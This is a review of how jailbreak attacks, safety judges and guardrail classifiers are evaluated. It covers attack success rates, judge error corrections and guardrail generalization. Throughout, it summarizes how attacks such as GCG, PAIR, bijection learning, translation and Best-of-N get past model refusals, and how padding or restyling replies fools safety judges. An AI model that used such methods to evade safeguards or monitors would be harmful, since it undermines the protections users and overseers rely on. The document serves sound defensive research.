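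Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers compare attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. Otherwise a paper can make GCG look slow by running it for its default 500 steps, even if it would have succeeded on many of the requests much sooner. They also want papers to distinguish attacks that try many prompts on the model until one works from attacks that prepare a single prompt and try it once. A company can spot a user who sends hundreds of similar requests, so a high attack success rate may be harder to achieve in practice with attacks that try many prompts.

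#### Best, average and combined settings

Maple and colleagues were mainly interested in how well one published ASR represents a whole family of attacks. They ran PAIR with three templates and one, two or three rounds, which makes nine settings. They also tested bijection learning, an attack that disguises requests in an invented code, with 36 settings. Two measures summarize the results. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

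VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is zero when all settings work equally well and close to one when a single setting accounts for nearly all the successful attacks. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

| Attack and target | Best setting | Mean of all settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
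| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the best single setting breaks 17% of the requests, while trying all 36 settings breaks 43%. A paper that tested one setting chosen at random would probably report a rate near zero.

The VSM depends on which settings the researchers put in the grid, because adding a few ineffective ones lowers the mean and raises the VSM without changing the threat. Union Coverage combines the effects of variety and repetition, because trying 36 settings also means making 36 attempts. The study has no control in which the best setting runs 36 times, so it isn't clear how much each effect contributes to the gain. The distinction may not matter much to someone defending a system, since an attacker can use both.

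Maple and colleagues agree that papers should report the ASR of the best setting, since attackers will use it. But they argue that even this figure understates what the attack can do, because an attacker isn't restricted to one setting. The label on a published figure may not make clear whether it covers one setting or several. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one well-known paper uses "Top-1 ASR" for the success rate of the single best template, while another uses it for a rate where the successful template can differ between requests. For bijection learning on Mistral 7B, the first definition gives 81% and the second gives 100%.

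### When the defense has already seen the test

A defense can also score well because its training data resembles the attacks in the test. Many automatic attacks search for a prompt that makes the model start its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, and most of the phrases supplied with HarmBench begin with "Sure, here". If developers train the model never to begin that way, these attacks will succeed less often, but the model may still give the harmful answer with different wording.

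R2D2, which HarmBench's developers trained against GCG, seems to be an example of this. According to Beyer and colleagues, it also resists AutoDAN, which aims at the same opening phrases as GCG, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on them. A paper that tested R2D2 only with GCG and AutoDAN would therefore have covered little more than one kind of attack.

Beyer and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in other models. They gave each model a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability it assigned to a reply beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". Several models with extra safety training gave that opening an extremely low probability, probably because similar phrases appeared in their training data. This is indirect evidence from a single prompt, and it doesn't show how much any published ASR would change, but it is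 a reason to distrust results from attacks that try to elicit that phrase.

The usual remedy is to separate the training requests from the test requests. This is difficult because the public collections include requests from one another. JailbreakBench, for example, overlaps with AdvBench. Beyer and colleagues propose fixed splits for training and testing, with new test requests released every few months.

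Choosing a defense using the same requests it is tested on is a milder version of the problem. *CASCADE* picked its recommended combinations of defenses using JailbreakBench, then tried them on two newer models with 200 HarmBench requests, only 13.5% of which overlapped with JailbreakBench. The combinations still cut the ASR by 85% to 100%. Both tests used the same five attacks, so they don't show how well the combinations work against new ones.

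### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a difference in ASR, such as 31% versus 89%, to be evidence that one system is safer or one attack stronger. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two ASRs are meant to measure are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its quantity.

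To define an attack success rate, a researcher has to specify which replies count as a success, what range of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed. Most papers are vague about at least one of these.

A 2023 paper on Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for a new attack that changed only the model's decoding settings. For GCG, the researchers took one reply per request. For their own attack, they took eight replies at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the one most likely to count as a success. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply will produce at least one success in 392 replies about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing patients' survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. The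 new attack may be better, as the paper claims, but a comparison with such unequal numbers of replies can't show that.

They also tested how often an attacker could succeed by repetition alone. They sent 160 harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and measured an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that comparison had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%.

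Papers should certainly include repetition as a baseline, but the 83% probably exaggerates how strong it is. In the *CASCADE* tests, unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B succeeded only 9% of the time after 80 attempts. Those tests used a lower temperature, a different judge and different requests. The requests may explain much of the gap, because many in the set of 160 are barely harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves complain. They checked its ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that had probably applied. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline.

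Poorly chosen requests also undermine comparisons between topics. If a model fails more often on adult content than on crime, the adult-content requests may have been milder. Even an identical procedure may not measure the same thing twice. If a company runs a public benchmark on its old model, trains the next model on the benchmark's contents and runs the benchmark again, the improvement is not evidence that the new model is safer.

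A 5% attack success rate (ASR) in one paper and a 15% ASR in another don't show which defense is better unless the attacker had the same access and number of attempts in both, and the requests were similarly difficult. The undefended models should also be the same, or the papers should at least report each model's ASR with and without the defense. Even when everything else matches, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's can make the comparison unreliable.

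### The case for small samples

Better measurement takes more compute and money. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG at its default settings needs 256,000 forward passes per request, and that PAIR, which uses less compute, still needs about 60,000 plus the judging. Xu and colleagues spent about 55,000 GPU-hours and $65,000 on JailTrickBench, with only 50 requests from AdvBench. Using all 520 would have made that part of the work roughly ten times as expensive. If journals and conferences required full datasets, many university groups could not afford to publish on the subject.

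Small samples are also enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests in a test, the 95% interval for the true success rate starts at 93%, so a bigger sample isn't needed to show that the defense has failed. Beyer and colleagues cite a paper that made a convincing case with 50 requests, using attacks adapted to each model. They also cite work on general ability tests in which 100 well-chosen questions gave nearly the same scores as the full set of more than 15,000.

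This argument is stronger for papers that break defenses than for papers that propose them. It makes no practical difference whether an attack's true success rate is 93% or 100%. But a defense that fails on 7% of requests is much worse than one that never fails, because an attacker who can try many requests will find the 7%. A larger sample also doesn't fix a weak attack. Testing a defense with ten times as many requests and the same outdated attack gives a narrower confidence interval around a success rate that is too low. With a fixed amount of computing, testing 50 requests with a strong attack will often reveal more than testing 500 with a weak one.

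Beyer and colleagues argue that small samples create work for other researchers. When each paper picks its own 50 requests, the next group has to rerun every earlier defense on its own selection before it can compare them. They suggest that each benchmark include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They worry that reviewers would accept the subset as sufficient, but a shared subset would still be better than private ones. If papers also published the result for each request, later researchers could compare defenses on the same requests and wouldn't have to allow for chance differences between samples.

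## How much does the judge of success change the result?

Two papers can use the same requests, attack and number of attempts but count different replies as successes. A well-known dispute of this kind began with *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach translated the 520 AdvBench requests into languages with little training data, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. The attack success rate (ASR) was 43% in Scots Gaelic and less than 1% in English.

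Souly and colleagues, who went on to build StrongREJECT, tried to reproduce this. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt. The team sent GPT-4 the original paper's example, a request for bomb-making instructions. The reply opened with apparent compliance, much like the excerpt in the paper, so they thought the replication had worked. But the rest of the reply was a list of generalities about planning, gathering materials and testing, of little or no use for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues report that the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent, and that several other published jailbreaks seemed to have the same problem.

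People labelled the replies behind the 43%, so a crude automatic judge doesn't explain it. Their guidelines counted a reply as a success if GPT-4 engaged with the request and stayed on topic, which a vague reply can do. They labelled complete nonsense "unclear", a separate category that made up 12% of the Scots Gaelic replies and 67% of those in Hmong. So both groups may have described the replies correctly but disagreed about what a jailbreak is. The original paper is still open to criticism because its abstract describes the successful replies as giving "actionable items", which the labels didn't require.

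### From refusal phrases to sub-questions

Keyword matching, the kind of judge that takes the least computation, counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Its verdicts on the same replies are perfectly reproducible but often wrong. Some researchers instead used existing toxicity or moderation filters, but Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, or give a criminal useful help in polite language.

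Fine-tuned classifiers are language models that researchers have trained for the job. HarmBench's judge, built on Llama 2 13B, reads a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and decides whether the reply is an instance of it. Its weights are public and fixed, so other groups can use exactly the same judge. (Similar classifiers also serve as guardrails.)

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. JailbreakBench's judge is told to give one overall verdict. The judge in JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, is told to check three conditions, all of which must hold, including that the reply adds something of substance and stays relevant. If the model is commercial, its provider can change it.

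StrongREJECT's judge follows a rubric. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Researchers also have to choose a threshold, often 0.5, to turn these scores into an ASR.

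JADES, a newer judge, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply relevant to each one, scores them and adds up the results. The aim is to stop fluent but irrelevant text from swaying the verdict. JailMeter has a similar aim, and extracts the relevant parts of the reply and judges only those.

### How well judges agree with people

Souly and colleagues had five people score each of 1,361 replies that four models gave to 17 jailbreaks, and compared nine automatic judges with the median human score. The table below shows some of the results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the bias is the judge's average score minus the human one. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

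| Judge | Bias | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Prompted judge from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching not only overstated success but also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. According to Souly and colleagues, this happened because the jailbreaks that are best at preventing refusals also tend to make the model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o has no reason to refuse. Its accuracy was 75% without a jailbreak and fell below 15% when the questions were encoded in Base64. A model impaired in this way rarely refuses but also rarely says anything useful, so keyword matching gives the jailbreak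 a very high success score.

StrongREJECT's comparison includes its own judge, which was built to measure the same thing the labellers were asked about. Mu's September 2026 comparison of six judges is more independent. Five of the six need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from the method. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled replies, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8%.

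The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, is harder to judge because its 330 replies include no outright refusals. People labelled 73 of them (22.1%) as successes. Mu published enough detail to calculate how many mistakes of each kind three of the judges made. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge identifies.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | ASR by this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
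| JADES | 95.2% | 92% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 89% | 5.8% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 85.5% | 75% | 11.7% | 25.8% |

The JailbreakBench prompt missed 18 real successes and counted 30 false ones, but most of these errors cancel out, so its ASR is less than four points too high. A judge can therefore get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual replies, and the errors may not cancel out with a different model or defense.

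The JADES team built JailbreakQR and the JailMeter team built JailMeter-Eva, so both datasets came from makers of the judges being compared. A team's idea of a successful jailbreak probably shapes both its judge and its dataset. It is reassuring that JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, and that JailMeter did not reach the top two even there. Still, all the replies are in English, and because of the shared model, Mu's results don't show how the JailbreakBench judge performs in its released form.

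### What changes when the judge changes

In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven attacks besides translation on three small open models, with 50 requests each. They judged success with the keyword list, the rubric judge and a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
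|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. No judge was the strictest on every attack, since the classifier gave translation a much higher success rate than the rubric did and DeepInception a much lower one. Keyword matching doesn't give an upper limit on the success rate either. On the model Vicuna 7B, PAP's success rate was 92% by keywords and 100% by the rubric, presumably because some replies contained a refusal phrase but still gave the requested help.

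The low figure for translation is credible because many of the replies that Nguyen and colleagues read only translated the request back, and Yong and colleagues would have labelled those "unclear". The other rubric figures are less certain because Nguyen and colleagues used StrongREJECT's instructions with a different model, Qwen3-30B, and didn't validate the combination. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for PAP, which scored highest under the rubric. The only check on the rubric judge is informal. In the test with 100 attempts at each plain request, one author's reading put the ASR at about 42%, compared with the judge's 50%.

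Rankings can also change when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had an attack success rate (ASR) of 64% under the rubric, compared with 32% for DeepInception. The researchers then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave DeepInception five replies per request instead of one. The rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Some of DeepInception's rise may be real and some may come from giving the judge five chances to make a mistake, but the published rates aren't enough to separate the two.

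Beyer and colleagues compared two good judges on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and had both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier judge 5,269,564 replies. As expected from its stricter definition of success, StrongREJECT gave lower rates. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change rankings. The gap differed clearly even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

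Beyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of the judges must often disagree with the human ground truth, but this follows only if each reply has a single correct label. Some of the gap could come from replies that count as jailbreaks under one definition and not the other, and the study had no human labels to separate these from judging errors. Either way, the choice of judge can decide which of two defenses looks better.

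### Correcting a measured success rate

Once researchers have settled on a definition, they can estimate how far a judge's errors distort the ASR. Call the true ASR a, the judge's recall r and its false positive rate f. Of all the attacks, a share a really succeed, and the judge recognises r of those. A share 1 − a fail, and the judge wrongly counts f of those as successes. Adding the two gives

measured ASR = r × a + f × (1 − a)

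Suppose a defense has a true ASR of 2%, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 6%, which is close to what Mu found for good judges. The measured ASR is then

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.98 = 7.7%

About three quarters of the successes reported for the defended model are false alarms. If the undefended model has a true ASR of 40%, the same judge measures 39.6%, because its misses and false alarms almost cancel. The judge therefore appears accurate on the undefended model but reports nearly four times the true ASR for the defended one.

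Several attempts per request make this worse. If no attack ever succeeds and the judge errs independently on each of ten replies, the share of requests that count as broken is

1 − 0.94^10 = 46%

The errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones, and that would lower the figure. The false positive rate also depends on the replies, and when a defense works, most of them are plain refusals that almost any judge classifies correctly. Both are reasons to measure the error rates on the actual test rather than ignore them.

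Solving the formula for a gives

a = (measured ASR − f) / (r − f)

and (0.077 − 0.06) / 0.84 brings back the 2%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen introduced it for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language-model judges. People label a calibration sample, and the judge's verdicts on the same replies give estimates of r and f.

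Those estimates are uncertain too, and the uncertainty carries over. With n judged replies, n₀ labelled failures and n₁ labelled successes, the variance of the corrected ASR is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + a² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

where m is the measured ASR. For a good defense a is close to zero, so the last term nearly vanishes, and what matters is how precisely researchers know the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and then spending the remaining effort on whichever kind of label narrows the interval most. For a defense that will usually mean failed attacks. The numbers are sobering. In the example above, even with unlimited test replies, 100 labelled failures leave an uncertainty of about five points either way. Getting it down to one point would take nearly 3,000.

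The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test replies as on the calibration sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for several models, using general knowledge questions rather than jailbreaks. On biology questions, r − f for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the worst case, a shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with apparent confidence. Because the formula divides by r − f, any mismatch in error rates has a larger effect when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f separately for each model.

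### When a defense changes the style of the replies

A defense paper compares a model with and without the defense, and applying the same judge correction to both can give wrong results. Suppose researchers calibrate the judge in the example on the undefended model, but the defended model writes stranger text that raises the false positive rate from 6% to 15%. If the true ASR is 2%, they would measure 16.5% and correct it to 12.5%. The error can also make a defense look better than it is. If the new style instead cuts recall to 50% while the false positive rate stays at 6%, a true ASR of 20% becomes 10.5% after correction.

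Shifts of this size do occur. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles while keeping the meaning. People then labelled the rewritten replies and confirmed that their harmfulness had barely changed. Rewriting the replies as stories raised the share of harmful replies missed by the HarmBench classifier from 12% to 36% and by WildGuard from 2% to 12%, but didn't raise Llama Guard's. Bullet points made little difference. The increase for HarmBench amounts to only 12 of the 50 harmful replies, so its exact size is uncertain. In a separate test, surrounding the replies with harmless text made WildGuard miss every harmful one. Eiras and colleagues presented this as a deliberate attack on the judge, but a defense that makes a model pad its answers with safe advice could conceivably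 have a similar, milder effect.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest human check of jailbreak judges so far. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier had flagged as harmful. The labellers agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, even though they counted partial compliance and didn't require the information to be correct. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and the judges' average accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

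The title overstates the case somewhat. One judge had already flagged every reply in the sample, so the replies were unusually hard to judge and included no ordinary refusals. The HarmBench classifier could therefore do badly here and still reach 88.3% in Mu's broader sample. But published ASRs count flagged replies as successes, so hard cases like these matter out of proportion to their number. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers accounted for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

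Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This is cruder than the correction Lee and colleagues use. It leaves out successes that the judge missed, and it can overcorrect when a request has several flagged replies, because one genuine success among them is enough for the request to count.

Beyer and colleagues tested no defenses, but they note in their limitations section that one defense, Circuit Breakers, could make judging less reliable. It trains a model to produce meaningless text when it is about to say something harmful. They cite earlier work in which judges had a higher false positive rate on Circuit Breaker models than on ordinary ones. A comparison that uses automatic judges would therefore make the defense look worse than it is.

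In one published comparison, a significant difference between two models disappeared when people rather than an automatic judge labeled the replies. The OpenAI paper on o1 that Beyer and colleagues examined for sample size reported how often o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted StrongREJECT's attacks. The automatic judge put the rates at 87.5% for o1 and 78.9% for Claude, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Human reviewers' labels, reported in the paper's appendix, put them at 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Compared with the human labels, the judge underrated Claude by about 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

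### Several judges and a hundred replies

Beyer and colleagues criticize automatic judges but want to keep using them. They recommend that each new attack or defense come with results from at least two common judges and a hand check of about 100 replies, as PAIR's designers did. They also give reasons to tolerate imperfect judges: language is ambiguous, no rule will settle every reply, and judges have improved as definitions have become more precise. Automatic judges are also the only practical option for millions of replies.

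Using several judges is a good way to check whether a result depends on the definition of success, but it protects less well against error because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently disagreed with the human labels. On replies that all the other judges had got wrong, where a majority vote would also have failed, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to 17%, 23% and 30% in three cases.

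The hand check is more valuable, though it works better for large errors than small ones. A hundred labels would easily reveal a judge whose flagged replies are 78% false alarms, or one that has stopped working on a defended model's output, but they can't establish whether a defense's true ASR is 2% or 5%. To catch these failures, the sample has to come from the defended model and include replies that the judge passed as harmless, or nobody will notice the successful attacks it missed.

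Many defense papers could check more replies by hand with little extra work. If a test has 100 requests and one reply to each, a person can read all 100 replies, and no correction for the judge's errors is needed. If it has 100 replies to each of 50 requests, 5,000 replies are too many to read, but a person can go through the flagged replies to each request and stop at the first real success. This removes the false positives that accumulate over repeated attempts. Reading a random sample of the unflagged replies shows roughly how many successes the judge missed.

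## Do guardrail classifiers keep their reported accuracy on new prompts?

A guardrail is usually a classifier, so researchers test it much as they test a judge. They run it on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. Published scores are often close to perfect but often drop when someone else picks the prompts. Some of the usual scores can change just because the mix of prompts changes, so a drop doesn't always mean that the guardrail is performing worse.

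### How a guardrail is scored

Most guardrails give each prompt a score, such as an estimated probability that it is harmful, and flag everything above a threshold. Comparing the verdicts with the labels gives four counts: harmful prompts flagged (true positives, TP), harmful prompts missed (false negatives, FN), harmless prompts flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless prompts passed. The common measures are

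recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As with a judge, recall is the share of harmful cases caught, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. F1 is low if either is low. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

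Suppose a guardrail catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on two test sets of 1,000 prompts.

| | 500 harmful, 500 harmless | 50 harmful, 950 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Harmless, passed | 480 | 912 |
| Precision | 95.7% | 54.2% |
| F1 | 92.8% | 67.7% |
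| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.7% |

The guardrail is equally good in both columns, but its F1 falls by 25 points while its accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) rises. Recall, the false positive rate and AUC don't depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts, so they are safer to compare across papers.

### Small classifiers against large ones

The mix of prompts had a large effect in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark of 15 defenses. The researchers trained several small classifiers and tested them on two sets of prompts. The first set came from the same collections as the training data, and 16% of its prompts were harmful. The second came from collections not used in training, and only 3.5% of its prompts were harmful.

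DeBERTa had the highest F1 of the small models on the first set, at 0.97, but scored 0.67 on the second. Its recall fell only from 96% to 91%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, which is a real deterioration. Even so, if the second set had contained the same share of harmful prompts as the first, F1 would have been about 0.88, so roughly two thirds of the drop comes from the second set's lower share of harmful prompts.

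On the second set, the small classifiers still did as well as guardrails that need far more memory and time:

| Defense | Recall | Precision | F1 | Memory | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained by IBM | 91% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.4 GB | 0.02 s |
| GPT-2, trained by IBM | 76% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.5 GB | 0.01 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94% | 40% | 0.56 | 16 GB | 0.95 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 50% | 45% | 0.47 | 16 GB | 0.14 s |
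| SmoothLLM | 56% | 10% | 0.16 | 13 GB | 18 s |

Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either the public datasets represent jailbreaks well enough for a small classifier to suffice, or larger guardrails generalize better and the datasets are too narrow to show it. Rerunning the benchmark on the same data can't show which is right. The small models also had an advantage because they were trained on labels that the benchmark's makers chose, while Llama Guard 2 came with its own definition of harm.

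SmoothLLM, the defense that takes a majority vote over altered copies of a prompt, had a different problem: it flagged too many harmless prompts. Judging from the published figures, it flagged about 15% of those in the first set and 19% in the second. Zizzo and colleagues single out BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, and XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. They complain that the defense's original evaluation did not reveal this weakness.

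The original paper, *SmoothLLM* (2023), used neither collection. It tested ordinary performance on four others and found some loss. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, one setting lowered the Vicuna model's accuracy from 77.4% to 71.9%. The two studies are compatible because *SmoothLLM* counted wrong answers, while the other study counted harmless prompts treated as attacks. Readers could not have predicted from the original results how the defense would handle a harmless question about killing a Python process.

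### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

The study's headline figure of 57.2 is this difference in accuracy, in percentage points, not an attack success rate (the share of attacks that the guardrail missed). Accuracy is an awkward measure here because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 32 points even though its behavior hadn't changed.

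Recall on the harmful prompts avoids this problem. Young doesn't give it separately for the two groups, but the published totals pin it down to a narrow range. (The ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts. WildGuard's totals don't quite add up, so its ranges are wider.)

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
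| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
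| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–85% | 37–48% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the recalculation. It caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones. WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian also did much worse on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its 26-point drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

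Young names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the model that generalizes best. Its recall held steady, but at only about 50%, and it correctly classified only 66% of the harmless prompts. An operator would probably still prefer a guardrail that catches 90% of familiar attacks and a third of unfamiliar ones.

The new prompts were meant to be hard. Most present a request as business, research or a security check, and Young acknowledges that this choice may favor styles expected to get past guardrails. Taken together, the ten models misclassified the 28 business prompts 97% of the time. The results are good evidence of a weakness against this kind of framing, but with only 135 harmful prompts, all from one study, they are a poor estimate of how often guardrails fail on new prompts in general.

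### From a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger fall. A detector from the company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on the paper's own set of 50 prompts and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. The paper presents this as evidence that the detector had memorized public attacks.

A simpler explanation is that the 200 prompts don't contain what the detector is built to catch. Half of them are harmful, but all are plain requests with no jailbreaks or planted instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection in English and states that it does not detect jailbreaks. A plain request for dangerous instructions contains no injection, so a detector that lets it through is working as described. The set of 50, by contrast, did include prompt injections.

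Other tests fit this explanation. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 35 guardrails and gave the same detector an overall score of 0.0003 out of 1. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also scored below 0.001. The overall score is a geometric mean of 19 results, most of them on harmful content, so a specialized detector that flags almost nothing in even a few categories scores near zero.

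*GuardNet* also mislabels the F1 of 0.000 as the highest at any threshold. A threshold that flagged all 200 prompts would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667, so the highest F1 cannot be lower than that. The 0.000 must come from a fixed threshold, and the detector's AUC of 0.60 indicates that its scores did contain a little information.

GuardNet, which Neves and colleagues built, does poorly on the same check. Its best F1 on JailbreakBench was 0.714, barely above the score for flagging every prompt, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. On the set of 50 prompts, its F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. They warn that choosing a threshold on the test data inflates the result, and acknowledge that the language model that wrote the 50 prompts may have reproduced known attacks.

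### Why published rankings disagree

Two groups can get different scores from the same model and the same prompts if they format the input differently. Most guardrails built on language models expect their input in a particular template. Young tried seven templates on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, enough to move it from last of the five to third.

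The test program then has to turn the guardrail's output into a verdict, which isn't always possible. Two guardrails in Young's test sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, leaving more than a third apparently without a usable verdict. Young counts missing verdicts as errors. Oblakov and colleagues exclude them, which in the worst case removed 421 of 1,709 prompts from a model's score. They point out that excluding them can raise a score but never lower it.

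Papers also define "F1" differently. Some report it for the harmful class only, while others report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. On a set of 945 replies, 61 of them harmful, the same verdicts from Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail gave a harmful-class F1 of 0.671 and a macro-F1 of 0.821. When they ran the same weights through their other test program, the harmful-class F1 was 0.756. The two runs differed by 15 false alarms and one miss, which changed the score this much because each false alarm lowers precision considerably when so few replies are harmful.

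The choice of benchmarks can reverse the ranking of two guardrails. WildGuard beat LlamaGuard-3-8B by 34 points in Young's test but came out slightly behind it in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, which includes a lot of Russian. Oblakov and colleagues' own model ranked third across all 19 groups of benchmarks and fifth after they removed the three groups they had built.

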